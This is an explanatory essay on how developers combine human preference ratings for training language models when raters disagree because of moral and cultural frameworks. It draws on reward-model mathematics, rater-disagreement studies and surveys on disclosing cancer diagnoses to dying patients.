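# Aggregating human feedback when raters disagree in their moral and cultural frameworks

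## How models learn from human judgments, and what a framework disagreement is

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train them first on very large collections of writing, then on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are called raters, or annotators. Aggregation turns the judgments of many raters into a single standard for the model.

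When raters agree, or differ only by mistake, combining their judgments is a statistical problem. But raters from different moral and cultural backgrounds sometimes disagree because they hold different views of what matters. More ratings then measure the disagreement more precisely but don't resolve it, and the model's developers have to decide, knowingly or not, whose judgment counts and how much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) places this problem within social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision.

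### From comparisons to a trained model

Consider a user who writes that her father is dying of cancer, that the family wants to keep the diagnosis from him, and that she does not know whether to tell him. A model might give her any of three answers:

- **F**: follow the family's wish.
- **S**: ask the father first how much he wants to know.
- **T**: tell him everything now.

Nobody has written rules that can rank answers on every subject people ask about. People can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one, and the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees the user's request (the prompt) with two answers and picks the better one.

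From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{F preferred to S}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(F)-r(S))}}$$

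Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. The formula also works in reverse. If F and S are the only answers in play and raters choose F 60 percent of the time, the lead that fits is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In practice the fitting goes through all the recorded comparisons at once and makes the following sum as small as it can, with $y^+$ for the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ for the other:

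$$\sum \ln\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so fitting gives the most weight to choices the function currently gets wrong. The finished function then has to score prompts and answers that no rater saw, for users who never rated anything.

The last stage trains the language model against these scores. Researchers call the trained model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and write it $\pi$. The aim is a high average score, less a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

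$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's, and is zero when the two are the same. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer, however different it was from the base model's own. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

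The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal when opinion is split. Suppose the base model gives F and S equally often and F has its lead of 0.41. At $\beta=1$ the trained model gives F 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. At $\beta=5$ it gives F 88 percent of the time, and at $\beta=10$ about 98 percent. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors can look minor in the scores but grow large in the policy.

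### The assumption of one shared preference

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. It uses one function $r$ for everyone, so every rater has the same probability of choosing a given answer over another. In the usual statistical interpretation, each rater perceives the same underlying scores plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the higher perceived score at that moment. Under this interpretation, two raters who choose differently share the same underlying preference and differ only because of the noise.

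Five raters judge the answers to the daughter. Three rank F first, then S, then T. Two rank S first, then T, then F. In pairwise comparisons, F beats both S and T by three votes to two, and S beats T by five to none. All five raters think it better to ask the father than to tell him everything at once, but they disagree about whether to follow the family's wish.

A developer who sees only the three-to-two count for F over S cannot tell whether all five raters waver and lean slightly towards F, or whether three would choose F every time and two never would. Further ratings bring the estimate closer to a preference that every rater shares if they waver, but to a count of how many people hold each view if their views are fixed. Asking the same people the same question again would help to distinguish the two cases, but according to Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, the major public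 datasets contain either one rater's label per item or a single consensus label, so they do not even show who disagreed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless no rater had more than a slight preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded items with high disagreement. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on this data scored the two answers in contested pairs about as far apart as those in pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training used every individual rating.

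### Five sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree through error, through ambiguity, through different factual beliefs, through taste, or because their frameworks differ. Each calls for a different response.

Error is the simplest cause of disagreement. A rater means to choose one answer and clicks on the other, or misreads the instructions. Xu and colleagues list sloppiness, misunderstood guidelines and faulty interfaces, all of which better training and design can reduce. Zhang and colleagues found that raters also disagree when the answers themselves contain errors, because one rater spots a mistake that another misses, or they differ on how much it matters. Such errors contributed to disagreement in 14 percent of the contested pairs they examined by hand in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

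When a task is ambiguous, raters may answer different questions. One prompt in HelpSteer2 was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer introduced itself as a server in ordinary prose, and the other displayed a command line. Both are fair readings of the prompt. The daughter's request is also ambiguous because she does not say whether her father has asked what is wrong with him. Two raters who make different assumptions about this may agree once she does. Guidelines can be ambiguous too. For example, an instruction to prefer the more helpful answer does not specify whether the answer should help the daughter or the father.

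Tighter guidelines do not always fix this. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

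Different factual beliefs can produce a disagreement that looks moral. A rater may put F first because he believes that the news would shorten the father's life. Real families have this fear. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, in eastern China. One, whose wife had suddenly got worse, was terrified that the shock of learning her diagnosis would speed her decline. In *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on older Korean Americans and found the worry that disclosure might hasten death. A rater who puts F first only because of this belief should change the ranking if the belief turns out to be false.

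Taste covers length, layout and tone. In MultiPref, one answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift was 356 words long, and another was 53. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the sample, present in 38 percent of contested pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Two raters might both want the daughter to get answer S but disagree about whether numbered steps suit a grieving person.

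That leaves disagreement about what matters in the case. The taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* has ten categories, and none of them is moral outlook. The closest are disagreements over refusals. In one example, a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically; one answer listed some, and the other stated that there are none. Raters could disagree here over what people owe to animals, or over whether such discipline works, which is a question of fact. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the raters, and agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their work makes a good case that most disagreement is not error, but it cannot show how much of that disagreement is moral. Finding that out requires tests designed for the purpose.

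### What a framework contains

A rater's framework consists of the considerations they count as relevant, the weight they give each one, the concepts they use to describe the case, and the standards of evidence they apply.

Raters can differ in each of these ways in the example of the dying father. They may differ in what they count as relevant, as when one treats the family's wish as a reason in its own right and another treats it only as a clue to what the father would want. They may differ in priorities, as when two raters care about both the father's say and the family's peace but rank them in opposite order. They may also differ in concepts, as when one describes silence as deceiving a patient and another describes it as carrying a burden for him.

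Differences in standards of evidence are easier to overlook. In one family that Hu and colleagues interviewed, the siblings disagreed about telling their mother and deferred to their eldest sister, partly because they felt that she understood their mother best. They took a close relative's sense of the patient as good evidence of what she could bear. A rater who accepts only the patient's own word would conclude that the family had not found out what she could bear.

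A framework disagreement is one that remains after removing errors, ambiguity and factual differences, and that comes from differing frameworks rather than taste. The distinction between framework and taste is not always clear. Xu and colleagues point out that raters weigh factual accuracy, conciseness and empathy differently. A rater who prefers the gentler of two answers to a dying person might like its style, or might have a view about how one ought to speak to the dying.

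Cognitive scientists distinguish between giving different verdicts on a case and representing the case differently. *Dimensions of Disagreement*, a preprint by Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), calls the first divergence and the second misalignment (a different use of the word from the one common in AI safety). Its example is Galileo's dispute with the Church. Galileo and the Pope gave opposite verdicts on whether the sun stands at the centre of the universe. But early sun-centred and earth-centred models made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so two astronomers could agree on nearly every forecast while representing the heavens quite differently.

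A single question can reveal divergence. Misalignment is harder to detect because it lies in how a person's judgments relate to one another. Psychologists often ask people to rate how similar items are to one another and then compare the patterns. Two people whose inner experience of red differs still have aligned representations if both place red closer to purple than to green. Researchers could in principle use the same method on moral cases, by asking raters whether keeping a diagnosis from a father is more like lying to him or more like sparing him a chore.

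Kraus and Kroll give an example closer to ordinary rating work, in which raters decide whether a text is religious speech that expresses an opinion. They expect raters to have little trouble with "Easter is a Christian holiday", since it states a fact. They expect raters to split over a remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!", because people have different mental models of what religious speech is. They don't report an experiment for this example.

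A framework disagreement can occur without misalignment, as when two raters describe the father's situation in the same words but weigh autonomy and family peace differently. Two raters may also put F first for unrelated reasons, in which case their agreement may vanish as soon as the details change. A pairwise comparison records only the verdict. Oktar and colleagues similarly argue that training on human feedback reduces divergence, because it rewards a model for outputs that match the raters' evaluations, but may leave deeper differences in place and hard to see.

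### How people divide over telling a dying patient

The five raters are invented, but their disagreement is well documented. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers of the same background as the respondent described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that death was probable, and who should decide about life support.

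| Share who said that | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should hear the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| the patient should hear that death is likely | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| the patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

In every group, at least 90 percent of respondents wanted the family to know, but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should. Most of the European American and African American respondents favoured patient autonomy, the principle that people have a right to know the truth about their illness and make their own choices. Many of the others held what Blackhall and colleagues call a family-centred model, in which the family hears bad news and makes hard decisions. Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of all three answers in regressions that also included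 education, income, religion and experience of illness.

These verdicts alone do not establish a framework disagreement, because some of the gap could come from differing beliefs about how bad news affects sick people. *Bioethics in a different tongue* (Blackhall, Frank and colleagues, 2001) reports the same team's follow-up interviews, which go further into the reasons. European American and African American respondents were more likely to see truth-telling as empowering, because it lets the patient choose. Korean American and Mexican American respondents more often saw it as cruel, and even harmful. Whether it is harmful is at least partly a factual question, but "cruel" describes the act itself, so evidence about survival times would not necessarily change that judgment.

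Answer S is close to the 1995 survey's recommendation that doctors ask patients whether they want to be informed and make decisions or would prefer their family to handle such matters. The paper defended this as a broader idea of autonomy that respects a patient's choice to leave things to relatives. The compromise is attractive but not neutral between the two camps, because it lets the father choose who makes the decisions. For someone who thinks the family should shield him from the whole matter, even asking him may reveal too much, so the three raters who put F above S need not have overlooked anything.

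A culture can also change which view it holds. Blackhall and colleagues recount that a 1961 survey found that 90 percent of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97 percent had a policy of telling them.

Members of the same ethnic or national group also disagree with each other. Among the Korean Americans in Los Angeles, 47 percent supported disclosing the diagnosis, but support was 25 percent among those aged 81 or more and 52 percent among the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, support was 83 percent for those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers, and 60 percent for the rest. Berkman and Ko (2009), in *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness*, asked 26 older Korean Americans in New York a similar question, and 23 thought that doctors should tell patients they have cancer. This small sample of volunteers does not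 overturn the larger survey, but it is a reason not to apply the 47 percent figure to Korean Americans in general.

Patients and their relatives can also disagree. Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of Chinese studies in which about 90 percent of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of family members chose to conceal it. The estimate for relatives is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 33 to 67 percent, but it is fairly clear that they favored disclosure less than patients did.

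A survey in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, comes closest to the daughter's question. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a doctor should withhold information from a patient when a family member requests it. Of the 203 people classed as cancer patients (a group that evidently includes relatives, since 74 were men), 51.5 percent disagreed and 43.1 percent agreed. But 171 of the 203 also said that patients should be informed of a cancer diagnosis, so at least 55 people held that view and still agreed with withholding information at a family's request. Some may have been thinking of the prognosis when they answered the question about withholding. Others may well believe that patients should generally know, but that a family's request can override this. Knowing such a person's view on honesty with patients would not be enough to predict how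 they would rank F and S, and knowing their nationality would help even less.

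## Collecting feedback that shows why raters disagree

Neither nationality nor a general opinion about honesty predicts how someone will rank the answers to the daughter, so developers have to learn this from the raters' own judgments. The usual format makes that hard because raters must pick one of two answers, and the dataset doesn't record what else the same person chose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that developers can learn the average opinion on a question from such data, but not the kind of disagreement behind it, however many ratings they collect.

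### What a forced choice hides

The proof deals with one comparison at a time, such as F against S. Each rater has fixed probabilities of preferring F, preferring S, and having no strict preference. Raters may lack a strict preference because they find the answers equally good, cannot compare them, or would rather not judge. If the form requires a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that these raters choose either answer with equal probability.

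Call the chance that a rater prefers F, minus the chance that the same rater prefers S, the rater's lean, $m$. It is 1 for someone who always prefers F, −1 for someone who always prefers S, and 0 for someone with no tendency either way. Three quantities then describe the group:

- The average direction, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$ over all raters.
- Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ between raters.
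- Non-binary mass, $\alpha$, is the average chance of having no strict preference.

Recorded answers can vary a great deal even when raters don't persistently disagree. This happens when every rater wavers in the same way, so they all have the same lean and $\tau$ is zero.

With forced choices, the share of raters who pick F is $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this expression. An even split therefore shows only that $\mu$ is zero, which fits three quite different groups:

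| Group | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Forced choice | Same rater, same question again | With a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between F and S | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | half give a different answer | half F, half S |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | nobody gives a different answer | half F, half S |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | half give a different answer | everyone takes the option |

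An uneven split leaves nearly as much open. Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly which combinations fit a given $\mu$:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If 60 percent of raters choose F, then $\mu$ is 0.2, and non-binary mass could be anything from zero to 0.8. At 0.8, only 20 percent of raters prefer F. The other 80 percent have no preference, and half of them chose F by chance. If non-binary mass is zero, persistent disagreement could still be anywhere from zero to 0.96.

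The three groups call for different treatment. Averaging makes sense for raters who waver, but two firm camps may need different answers for different users, and raters without a preference may need a better question. The paper shows formally that if two groups make the same forced choices but call for different treatment, any rule that relies on those choices alone will be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups, however many ratings it uses.

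The fair coin is a generous assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose that 40 percent of raters have no preference, that the rest divide evenly between F and S, and that the undecided pick whichever answer appears first three times out of four. If F always appears first, 60 percent of raters will choose it although opinion is evenly balanced, so even the average direction in the data is wrong. Showing the answers in random order removes this bias, but it would not correct a tendency among undecided raters to pick, for instance, the longer answer.

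### Asking the same rater twice

The table suggests one remedy. People in firm camps repeat their answers and people who waver often do not, so developers can put the same question to the same rater a second time. They then compare two rates. $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers:

$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

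Subtracting one from the other removes $\mu$ and leaves

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}})$$

Suppose 60 percent of a large group choose F over S. Two raters picked at random will disagree 48 percent of the time, since $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. If raters contradict their own earlier answer 10 percent of the time, persistent disagreement is $2\times(0.48-0.10)=0.76$, not far below the maximum of 0.96 for a 60–40 split. If they contradicted themselves 48 percent of the time, persistent disagreement would be zero, and everyone in the group would lean slightly towards F.

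At least two kinds of group could produce 0.76. In the first, about 61 percent of raters favour F, 39 percent favour S, and each picks their favourite about 95 percent of the time. In the second, half of the raters always choose F, 30 percent always choose S, and 20 percent have no preference and choose at random. In both groups, F gets about 60 percent of the choices and raters contradict themselves about 10 percent of the time. Repeats have ruled out a group of waverers, but they cannot show whether the remaining inconsistency comes from occasional slips or from a minority who cannot decide.

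The method requires the two answers to be independent given the rater's disposition. A rater who repeats a remembered answer to seem consistent makes $\tau$ look larger than it is, and one who changes their mind between sessions makes it look smaller. Separating the two questions with time and other work should make the first answer harder to remember, but too long a gap gives raters time to reconsider.

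A high $\tau$ also does not prove that raters disagree because of their frameworks. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a stable difference between raters may come from different readings of the task or different scoring habits. A rater who always prefers short answers will be just as consistent as one who always sides with the family. Repeat ratings do show that the difference will persist as more ratings arrive.

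### Allowing ties and abstentions

The other remedy is to let raters decline to choose. The share who do so directly estimates $\alpha$, and $\mu$ is the share who choose F minus the share who choose S. Developers can't estimate $\tau$ from this option alone, because waverers and firm camps both split evenly between F and S, as the table shows. They need both the repeats and the extra option to estimate all three quantities.

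A single button for every response other than F or S still merges different reactions. One rater may think that F and S would serve the father equally well. Another may feel that one answer honours the family and the other honours the father, with no common scale for comparing them. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "no preference" option gives only the total of such responses, while separate options for "equally good" and "cannot compare" give the share of each. This distinction is useful when raters come from different frameworks, because "cannot compare" may signal a conflict of values, while "equally good" does not.

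Developers can also repeat a question that has the extra option to learn whether the same people keep declining, and whether those who often decline lean towards F or S when they do choose. All this assumes that raters use the option as intended, but a tired rater might press it to save effort.

### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn their three quantities into a simple decision rule. The developer sets one threshold for $\alpha$ and one for $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is above its threshold, the developer asks for more feedback or holds off. Otherwise, a $\tau$ above its threshold means treating users differently, and a $\tau$ below it means averaging. The number of ratings needed depends on the margin, $\Gamma$, which is the smallest distance between any question's true values and the thresholds. For $Q$ questions and a chance of at most $\delta$ that even one decision is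 wrong, it is enough to collect

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

repeat pairs per question. With a margin of 0.2, 100 questions and a 5 percent chance of error, $32/0.04$ is 800 and $\ln(12{,}000)$ is about 9.4, which makes roughly 7,500 pairs for each question. Similar formulas, with 128 and 2 in place of 32, add about 30,000 ordinary forced choices and 470 answers with the option to abstain. That comes to more than 45,000 judgments for a single question, whereas the whole of MultiPref has about 40,000.

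No one could collect that much feedback for every question, but the formula covers the worst case. It relies on an inequality that assumes only the range of the answers, and it guards against an error on any of the 100 questions. The paper's simulations of recovery used far less feedback, with 512 forced choices and at most 64 repeat pairs per question. The main simulation used 360 artificial questions of three kinds, with $\tau$ and $\alpha$ either at 0.02 or at 0.35 and both thresholds at 0.15. A rule based on forced choices alone did no better than chance. Repeats alone found the questions with firm camps but could not pick out those on which many raters had no preference, and abstentions alone had the opposite weakness. With both repeats and abstentions, the rule reliably recovered all three kinds.

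The simulation measured the share of correct decisions, which is an easier standard to meet than making no errors. When the division is strong, 64 pairs give a fairly useful estimate. In the example with 10 percent self-contradiction, the estimate would be 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 0.9. But 64 pairs would be too few to tell whether a question with a true value of 0.2 lies above or below 0.15.

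All the tests in the paper were synthetic. The researchers generated the answers from the same equations they wanted to check and fitted no reward model. The simulated raters had no memory of earlier answers and never got tired, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how well the method works with people.

### How many comparisons each rater should make

Repeating a question shows how firm a rater is about one case, while asking the same rater different questions shows which judgments go together. For example, a second prompt might have a son ask whether to pressure his mother into an operation that the family wants and she has refused. One answer supports the family's wishes and the other supports the mother's refusal.

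In one hypothetical group of raters, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random. In another, half always side with the family and half always side with the patient. If each person answers only one of the two prompts, both groups split 50–50 on both prompts, so the results don't distinguish them. The difference shows when each person answers both prompts. Among the indifferent raters, each of the four possible pairs of answers appears about a quarter of the time. In the polarised group, half side with the family twice and half side with the patient twice.

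Halpern and colleagues describe two proofs of this limit on single comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved it for raters who choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved it for raters who always choose the answer they value more. Both proofs use a linear model. A computer represents each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, $\phi$. Each rater has a list of weights, $\theta$, and values an answer at $\theta\cdot\phi$, the sum of the answer's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. A rater who compares F with S therefore reveals only whether $\theta\cdot(\phi_F-\phi_S)$ is positive or negative.

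According to Ge and colleagues, one comparison each from enough raters is enough to estimate the average weights, and so to find the answer with the highest average value. But it doesn't show how widely the weights vary. For example, if every rater has a counterpart with exactly opposite weights, every question splits 50–50, whether people form two tight camps or spread evenly over all possible priorities. A developer who wants to avoid answers that delight some users and appal others would need to know which kind of population they have.

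Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights in this model. One comparison is also enough if raters grade their preference as strong or weak, and many datasets already include these grades. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking raters to pick the best of three answers, and recording how long they take to decide, since response times carry information about the strength of a preference.

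The result holds only under fairly demanding conditions. Developers must sample many raters and produce pairs of answers that differ along any chosen direction of the embedding. It is difficult to write two answers that differ in their respect for the family but not in anything else, such as length or warmth. The values must also be linear in the embedding, which means that all raters share one description of the answers and differ only in how they weight its parts. This suits raters whose frameworks differ only in priorities, but not raters who use different concepts to describe the case. Repeating a single question does not require linearity, but it provides no information about questions that were not asked.

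### Asking which answers are acceptable

Raters can also judge each answer separately, as they did in Malaysia for *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper's opening example is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both years are reasonable answers, but a method that keeps the most popular one trains a model to give only that year.

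The researchers took topics from nearly 693,000 utterances on Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts for which cultural, religious or regional background might matter. Three models each answered the prompts. Twenty participants, chosen to cover Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous groups and a wide range of ages, marked answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason for each. The researchers then removed incoherent prompts and those with missing ratings, which left 107 prompts with three raters each.

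On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), two or more answers each had majority support, meaning at least two of the three raters accepted them. Only 21 prompts had a single answer with majority support, and one had none. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt would have hidden most of this. The answers labelled C were selected as the most accepted on just 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73. Part of that gap may come from ties, which are bound to be common with three raters and which Chua and colleagues break by an arbitrary rule.

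Lenient raters with no cultural differences could produce the 79 percent figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65 percent. If every rating were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted answers, almost exactly what the study found. The figure is still relevant to developers because it shows how much acceptable material they leave out by choosing a single winner. The evidence for distinct cultural frames comes from the written reasons, some of which defend the discarded answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

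The study's design has other limits. Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random without balancing raters' backgrounds, so all three raters of a prompt might belong to one community. They did not train a reward model or a language model on the ratings, so they could not show what a model would lose. The study is also much smaller than cross-cultural datasets such as PRISM, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. The study's format is still useful for the daughter's case, because a pairwise comparison cannot show whether the two raters who rank S first also find F acceptable. If they do, the developer faces a milder problem than if they think it wrong to give F at all.

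### What to record

Besides repeats, graded preferences and options to decline, a dataset that is meant to explain disagreement needs some information about the people behind the judgments:

- An identifier for each rater, attached to every judgment. Without one, nobody can calculate $D_{\text{same}}$ or see which judgments go together. Cultural consensus analysis, which tests whether a group's answers follow one shared pattern, also depends on it.
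- The rater's reasons, in their own words. These can separate someone who puts F first out of fear that the news would hasten the father's death from someone who thinks that such matters belong to the family.
- The language of the prompt and of the reasons, and the languages the rater normally uses. An ethnic label alone would have concealed the gap that the Los Angeles survey found between Mexican Americans who used more English and those who used less.
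- Background that could bear on the question, such as age, region, religion, and experience of caring for a dying relative. These details help to explain a disagreement, but they are no substitute for asking the rater.

Identifiers, demographic details and written reasons all make it easier to work out who a rater is. A random code can link a rater's judgments without using their name, but it also ties together everything they have said. Age, region and religion may identify someone in combination, especially in a small community or a group of 20. Written reasons are riskier, because a rater who explains an answer about a dying father may well describe their own. Developers can store names separately, restrict access to the reasons, and publish rates of disagreement instead of individual records. They can also merge categories, but broad categories may hide the differences the data were meant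 to show. The raters with the most unusual views are also often the easiest to identify.

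## Testing whether a disagreement is error, ambiguity, taste or framework

A developer who has recorded rater identifiers, responses to repeated questions and written reasons can test why raters disagree about an answer by ruling out error, ambiguity and taste one at a time. If raters still disagree after these checks, and disagree in the same way across related cases, their frameworks probably differ.

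| Check | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question to the same raters | slips, guesses, answers from people with no view | ambiguity, factual beliefs, taste, framework |
| Clarify the prompt or guideline | different readings of the task | factual beliefs, taste, framework |
| Supply agreed facts | different factual beliefs | taste, framework |
| Ask for reasons | preferences that raters themselves put down to style | framework, and taste that raters dress up as principle |
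| Look for a pattern across items | one-off reactions and hidden taste | framework |

Repeat questions come first because they give a baseline for the other checks. Suppose 10 percent of raters change their answer when they see the same question again. If 12 percent change it after a clarification, the clarification had almost no effect, whereas 40 percent would indicate a large one. Showing the old wording again to a random half of the raters and the new wording to the rest is safer still, because time and fatigue then affect both halves equally.

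Developers can't run all these tests on every prompt, so they need to choose where to start. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The first is to select pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which made up 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2. The second is to use a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer rather than a single score. Their model distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a model can flag a prompt as divisive, but it doesn't show why raters disagree.

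### What the checks are likely to find

The same researchers drew up their list of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. One pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Besides length and errors, they found these:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
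| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |

Style accounts for much of the disagreement in both datasets, and clearer requests could settle perhaps a fifth of all disagreements. Disputes over safety refusals, where moral outlook is most likely to matter, are fairly common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. Differences of a few points mean little in samples this small, but this 16-point gap suggests that the amount of framework disagreement depends heavily on what users ask about. A developer building a model for medical or family advice can't assume that either dataset's percentages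 will apply.

### Repeating the question

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should check whether ratings express preferences at all before combining them. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. *Non-attitudes* are answers from people who have no view but respond because the form requires an answer. *Constructed preferences* are those people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. *Measurement artifacts* come from a faulty or misread task.

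The researchers used two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases, and in 44 of those 136 the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated an exchange of greetings ("Hello", "Hi there!") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

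Those 44 cases show that people contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases in which the scores differed. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues count an unstable response as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all the unstable ratings of generic content were non-attitudes follows from the definition.

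Rewording a question, unlike repeating it, also tests whether a rater's answer depends on the wording. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

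A moral question may have no neutral paraphrase. If a developer rewords "keep the diagnosis from him" as "spare him the diagnosis", some raters might change their answers. They could be careless, or they could see sparing someone and keeping something from him as different acts within their moral framework, in which case the rewording changed the question for them. Repeating the question word for word avoids this problem.

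Developers do better to give unstable judgments less weight than to drop the raters who made them, because dropping raters changes whose view prevails. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so the filter also removed many of the more lenient raters. Part of that link may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves the trained model. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about which raters were inconsistent, so screening raters in advance by these traits would not work.

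### Clarifying the question without answering it

Asking raters the same question again cannot reveal that they interpret it differently if each rater's interpretation stays the same. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. In the daughter's case, the developer can add the missing details (her father has not asked what is wrong with him) and say whether "helpful" means helpful to her or to him.

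That last clarification leans towards a moral position. A developer who doesn't want to take one can test both versions, asking half the raters to judge what would help the daughter and the other half what would help the father. If raters agree within each half, they originally disagreed only because they read the instruction differently. If both halves remain split, something other than the wording is causing the disagreement.

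Some researchers hold that guidelines should settle disagreement. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* annotation, in which raters apply the developer's view, from *descriptive* annotation, in which raters give their own. The prescriptive approach is useful to a company that has decided how its model should handle medical secrets, because the company needs data that follow its decision. A rater who departs from a clear rule has made a mistake. A written rule is also easier to criticize than an unexplained majority.

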